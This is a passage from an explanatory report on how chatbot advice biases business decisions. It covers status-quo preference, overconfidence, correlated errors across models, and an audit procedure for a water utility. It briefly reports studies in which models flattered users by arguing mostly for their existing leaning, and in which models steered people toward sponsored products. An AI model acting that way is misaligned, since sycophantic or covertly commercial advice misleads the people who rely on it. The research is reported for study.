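Models can also favour whatever is already in place, which could make them less likely to recommend adopting AI. Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada wrote more than 7,500 questions about car purchases, recipes, home heating and policies that affect the climate. They put each question to at least six of 11 models, using nearly 55,000 prompts in total. *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (University of Waterloo, 2026) reports that models asked whether to proceed with a plan said yes 70% of the time if it was already in place and 34% if it was new.

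ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) adds that this result comes from six chatbots and that the trade-off was the same under both descriptions. A general tendency to say yes or no can't explain the gap, because it would affect the answers to both descriptions. The two rates average 52%, so these chatbots had almost no overall lean. Some of the 36-point gap could be reasonable, since cancelling a plan wastes the work already done and starting one costs money. But *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) reports that across 28,800 prompts, models were 7.5 times more likely to advise keeping an existing policy than changing it, even when that policy was bad for the climate.

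The bias isn't universal, as ScholarPeer reports no clear bias in the advice on recipes and home heating. But PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* offers some support from another field. It describes an experiment in which models facing moral dilemmas recommended doing nothing more often than people did.

A preference for existing plans is compatible with a preference for fashionable ones, because the two studies asked different questions. Romasanta and colleagues asked which of two strategies a company should choose, while the Waterloo team told the models which plan was already in place. A model could recommend AI to a company that hasn't chosen anything yet but advise against it when told that the company has a working system without AI. A company that has already bought an AI system might be advised to keep it.

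The Waterloo results on cars are also evidence against the idea that models overrate every fashionable technology. Electric cars are heavily publicised, but models recommended them less often than people were buying them in both Norway and Canada. The models did recommend them more often to users in Norway, where sales are very high. Old training data could explain the gap between recommendations and purchases if sales have been rising, but the models still underrated electric cars relative to what buyers chose.

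### Does the advice change decisions?

These habits matter to a company only if its managers follow the advice. In the most relevant experiment, *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use. Some then consulted ChatGPT, and others talked to their peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to their peers became more conservative and more accurate.

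One share price over one period is weak evidence, because the optimists would have looked right if the price had jumped. The experiment also does not show that ChatGPT was too optimistic about AI in particular. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that it relied on past price trends, which could have had the same effect for any share that had been rising. A second group of executives forecasting the share price of, say, a supermarket chain that had risen as much would have helped to distinguish optimism about AI from reliance on price trends.

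What models write also affects what people buy. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* found that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. The summaries changed the sentiment of the reviews in 26.5% of cases, and the researchers attribute the extra purchases to the summaries' more positive framing. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a study of 2,012 people, found a larger effect from deliberate persuasion. When a model was instructed to promote sponsored products, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 26.8% when the model only listed them first and 22.4% with ordinary search results. Most of the increase therefore came from what the model wrote about the products, not from their position in the list.

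People may also stop admitting uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants had access to AI advice that was usually wrong. They almost stopped answering "I don't know", gave more wrong answers, and were more confident in them. Putting money at stake partly restored their caution. Similarly, people in a Wharton study accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, according to Constantin's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (2026).

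Other experiments found no effect or a helpful one. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. On average, people who discussed the decision with ChatGPT gave £25.80, those who discussed it with a person gave £28.30, and those with no adviser gave £30.40. The differences weren't statistically significant, although participants rated ChatGPT as far more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers.

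The same experiment suggests that results from studies that test models in isolation, including the one by Romasanta and colleagues, may not hold in conversation. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation with real people, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90, because it adapted to what each person seemed to want. A manager who says early in a conversation that the company needs to cut prices may hear much less about differentiation than the single-question results suggest.

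*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a much broader experiment, with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, from investing to dividing money with a stranger. Before chatting with a model, each participant said which way they were leaning. The model gave 63% more arguments for that side than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't chat. On questions with a correct answer, chatting also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3% had expected the model to push people further apart.

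That is mostly good for users, but it also suggests how a bias could spread. If advice draws people towards the same view and that view overrates AI's importance, a board that started out divided could end up agreeing on a mistake.

In management tasks, models seem to influence how people think about a problem more reliably than they improve the outcome. MIT Sloan Management Review's *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making* reports that managers who used ChatGPT for a problem with staff behaviour and working conditions were more likely to propose controls on employees than people-centred solutions. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, 348 people predicted which of two startups would be more successful. Those with a model described the problem differently, but their predictions weren't significantly better. Further analyses suggested that they had more information than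 they could handle.

None of these experiments measured how people act on advice that overrates AI. Researchers could test this directly by giving managers one of two lists of investment options, identical except for AI's position, and asking them to divide a budget among the options.

### Asking several models

A manager who distrusts one model might ask seven and follow the majority. If each model were right 70% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 87% of the time. If all seven always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and their agreement makes a mistake harder to spot.

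Models are somewhere between those extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests and 42% on another, at least about double the baseline rates. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors matched. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote didn't always select the correct answer.

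In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gives a limit on how accurate voting can be. If there is a share β of questions that every model gets wrong, no method of picking one of their answers can be right on more than 1 − β. In one test, 67 models all failed the same 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, so the limit was 94.8%. Chen found that combining models rarely beats the best single one, and that any gain comes from models that fail on different questions.

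Numerical estimates have the same problem. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 fairly small open models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. For the typical model, 90.6% of the variation in error came from errors that all its answers to a question shared. Thirty answers therefore carry about as much information as

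30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) ≈ 1.1

independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with at least 74% if the errors on each question had been unbiased. Letting copies of a model debate made their answers 93% less spread out but left the shared error almost unchanged. A team that watched the debate would see growing agreement and might easily mistake it for growing accuracy.

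Mixing five models of similar accuracy helped more. It reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams made up of one model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

The percentages from these tests don't apply to strategy questions, which usually have no correct answer, but the general problem does. A manager who consulted all seven models in the study by Romasanta and colleagues would probably have got several answers in favour of differentiation and hardly any against it. Asking more models is still worthwhile for judgements that vary at random. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* notes that single models can be unreliable, and cites earlier work on 60 business models as evidence that combining evaluations can help. Averaging reduces random error, but a preference for AI that all the models share would remain.

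### A procedure for a strategy team

A team can take several precautions that don't require an unbiased model. Suppose a water utility wants a list of the main risks to its service over the next ten years.

1. The team writes its own list before anyone opens a chatbot. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* describes a trial with 305 MBA students in which models increased the number of options students considered. When students used a model while still defining the problem, their options also became less focused. That didn't happen when they used it only afterwards, to suggest and evaluate options.

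2. The team asks its question in neutral words and states the period it cares about. It leaves out "right now", "emerging" and "disruptive", because wording of that kind can bring AI into an answer.

3. It asks many times, each time in a new conversation, with a few different wordings. If the question lists options, their order should vary too. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that models turn small accidents of presentation, such as order, into stable preferences.

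4. It asks the same questions about a rival technology. If the team asks how AI could disrupt the utility, it should also ask how internet-connected sensors could, and compare how serious the answers sound.

5. It describes each major proposal both as an existing plan and as a new one. If a model would keep an AI leak-detection system but wouldn't buy the same system, the team has learned more about the model than about leaks.

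6. It asks for a complete plan on the assumption that AI changes little in the next ten years, and another on the assumption that AI changes a great deal. Spending that appears in both plans, such as replacing old pipes, doesn't depend on who is right about AI. The University of Duisburg-Essen similarly advises asking for strong arguments for the unfashionable option.

7. It checks the answers against base rates, meaning how often each kind of event has happened at this utility and others like it.

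The team can also check a model's numbers by asking for some that the team already knows, such as the number of burst pipes in each district last year. If the estimates are consistently 30% too high, the team can reduce similar estimates accordingly. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that this kind of correction removed the models' average bias but not the errors on individual questions. The correction would therefore make a total across districts more reliable, but the figure for any one district would still be unreliable.

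Nobody has tested whether the whole procedure leads to better strategy. A trial supports the first step, and the third and fifth address biases that researchers have measured. The sixth is mainly common sense. The full procedure takes time, so a team might reserve it for decisions that would be hard to reverse.

### Auditing the utility's risk list

Here is an invented audit of the second step. The team asks a model, "What are the top five emerging risks to our water supply right now?" in 40 separate conversations. AI appears in 28 of the lists. It then asks, "What are the top five risks to our water supply?" another 40 times, and AI appears in 12. The shares are 70% and 30%, and the 95% interval for the difference is

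0.70 − 0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 40 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 40) ≈ 0.40 ± 0.20,

or about 20 to 60 percentage points. Random variation between runs is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. With this model, these two wordings produce different amounts of AI, and a board that saw only the first set of lists would get a misleading idea of how consistently the model treats AI as a top risk.

The gap doesn't show which wording gives the better answer, because "emerging" risks are new ones and AI is newer than drought. The 30% isn't unbiased either, and it could be too low if the utility has just connected its pumps to a system run by AI.

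The audit also can't show whether the wording affects AI more than other new technologies. Suppose the team runs a separate audit for internet-connected sensors and finds them in 26 of 40 lists with the first wording and 11 of 40 with the second. That gap is 37.5 points, only 2.5 smaller than the gap for AI, which suggests that the wording favours new technology in general. But the interval for the difference between the gaps runs from about −26 to +31 points, so the wording could still have a much larger effect on AI than on sensors. To narrow the margin to 10 points either way, the team would need about 325 runs for each wording in each audit.

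The utility's records are a better guide to what belongs on the list. Suppose it had 60 serious interruptions in ten years: 34 from burst pipes, 15 from power cuts, eight from contamination and three from faulty control software. AI caused none of them. This is a good reason to put pipes above AI, however the model ranks them, but it doesn't mean that the risk from AI is zero. Even if the risk had been constant, ten years without an incident would be compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3 a year, or one incident every three or four years. The risk has probably not been constant, because AI could do so little ten years ago.

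### Correcting too far

If a team measures a 40-point gap, crossing AI off the list or telling the model not to mention it would remove the justified mentions along with the fashionable ones. Forecasters have often underestimated AI's progress, and the models in the Waterloo study recommended too few electric cars relative to what people were buying. A team that treats every mention of AI as hype could also underestimate it.

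It makes more sense to examine the claim behind each mention of AI. "Disruption from AI" includes no explanation of how anyone would lose their water, so the team can drop it unless the model can provide one. "AI-assisted attacks on pump controls" describes a real danger, but most of that danger would exist without AI. The team should list it with the utility's other security risks, then ask its security staff how much AI adds to it.

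A rare mention can also be important. Suppose only one of the 40 neutral lists includes data centres' need for cooling water. On a hot day, the utility can supply 110 million litres and its customers already use 100 million. If a developer has applied to build a data centre that would need another 8 million, AI's growth would take up most of the spare capacity. The team should put this on its risk list, even though it appeared only once, and check the figures with the developer.
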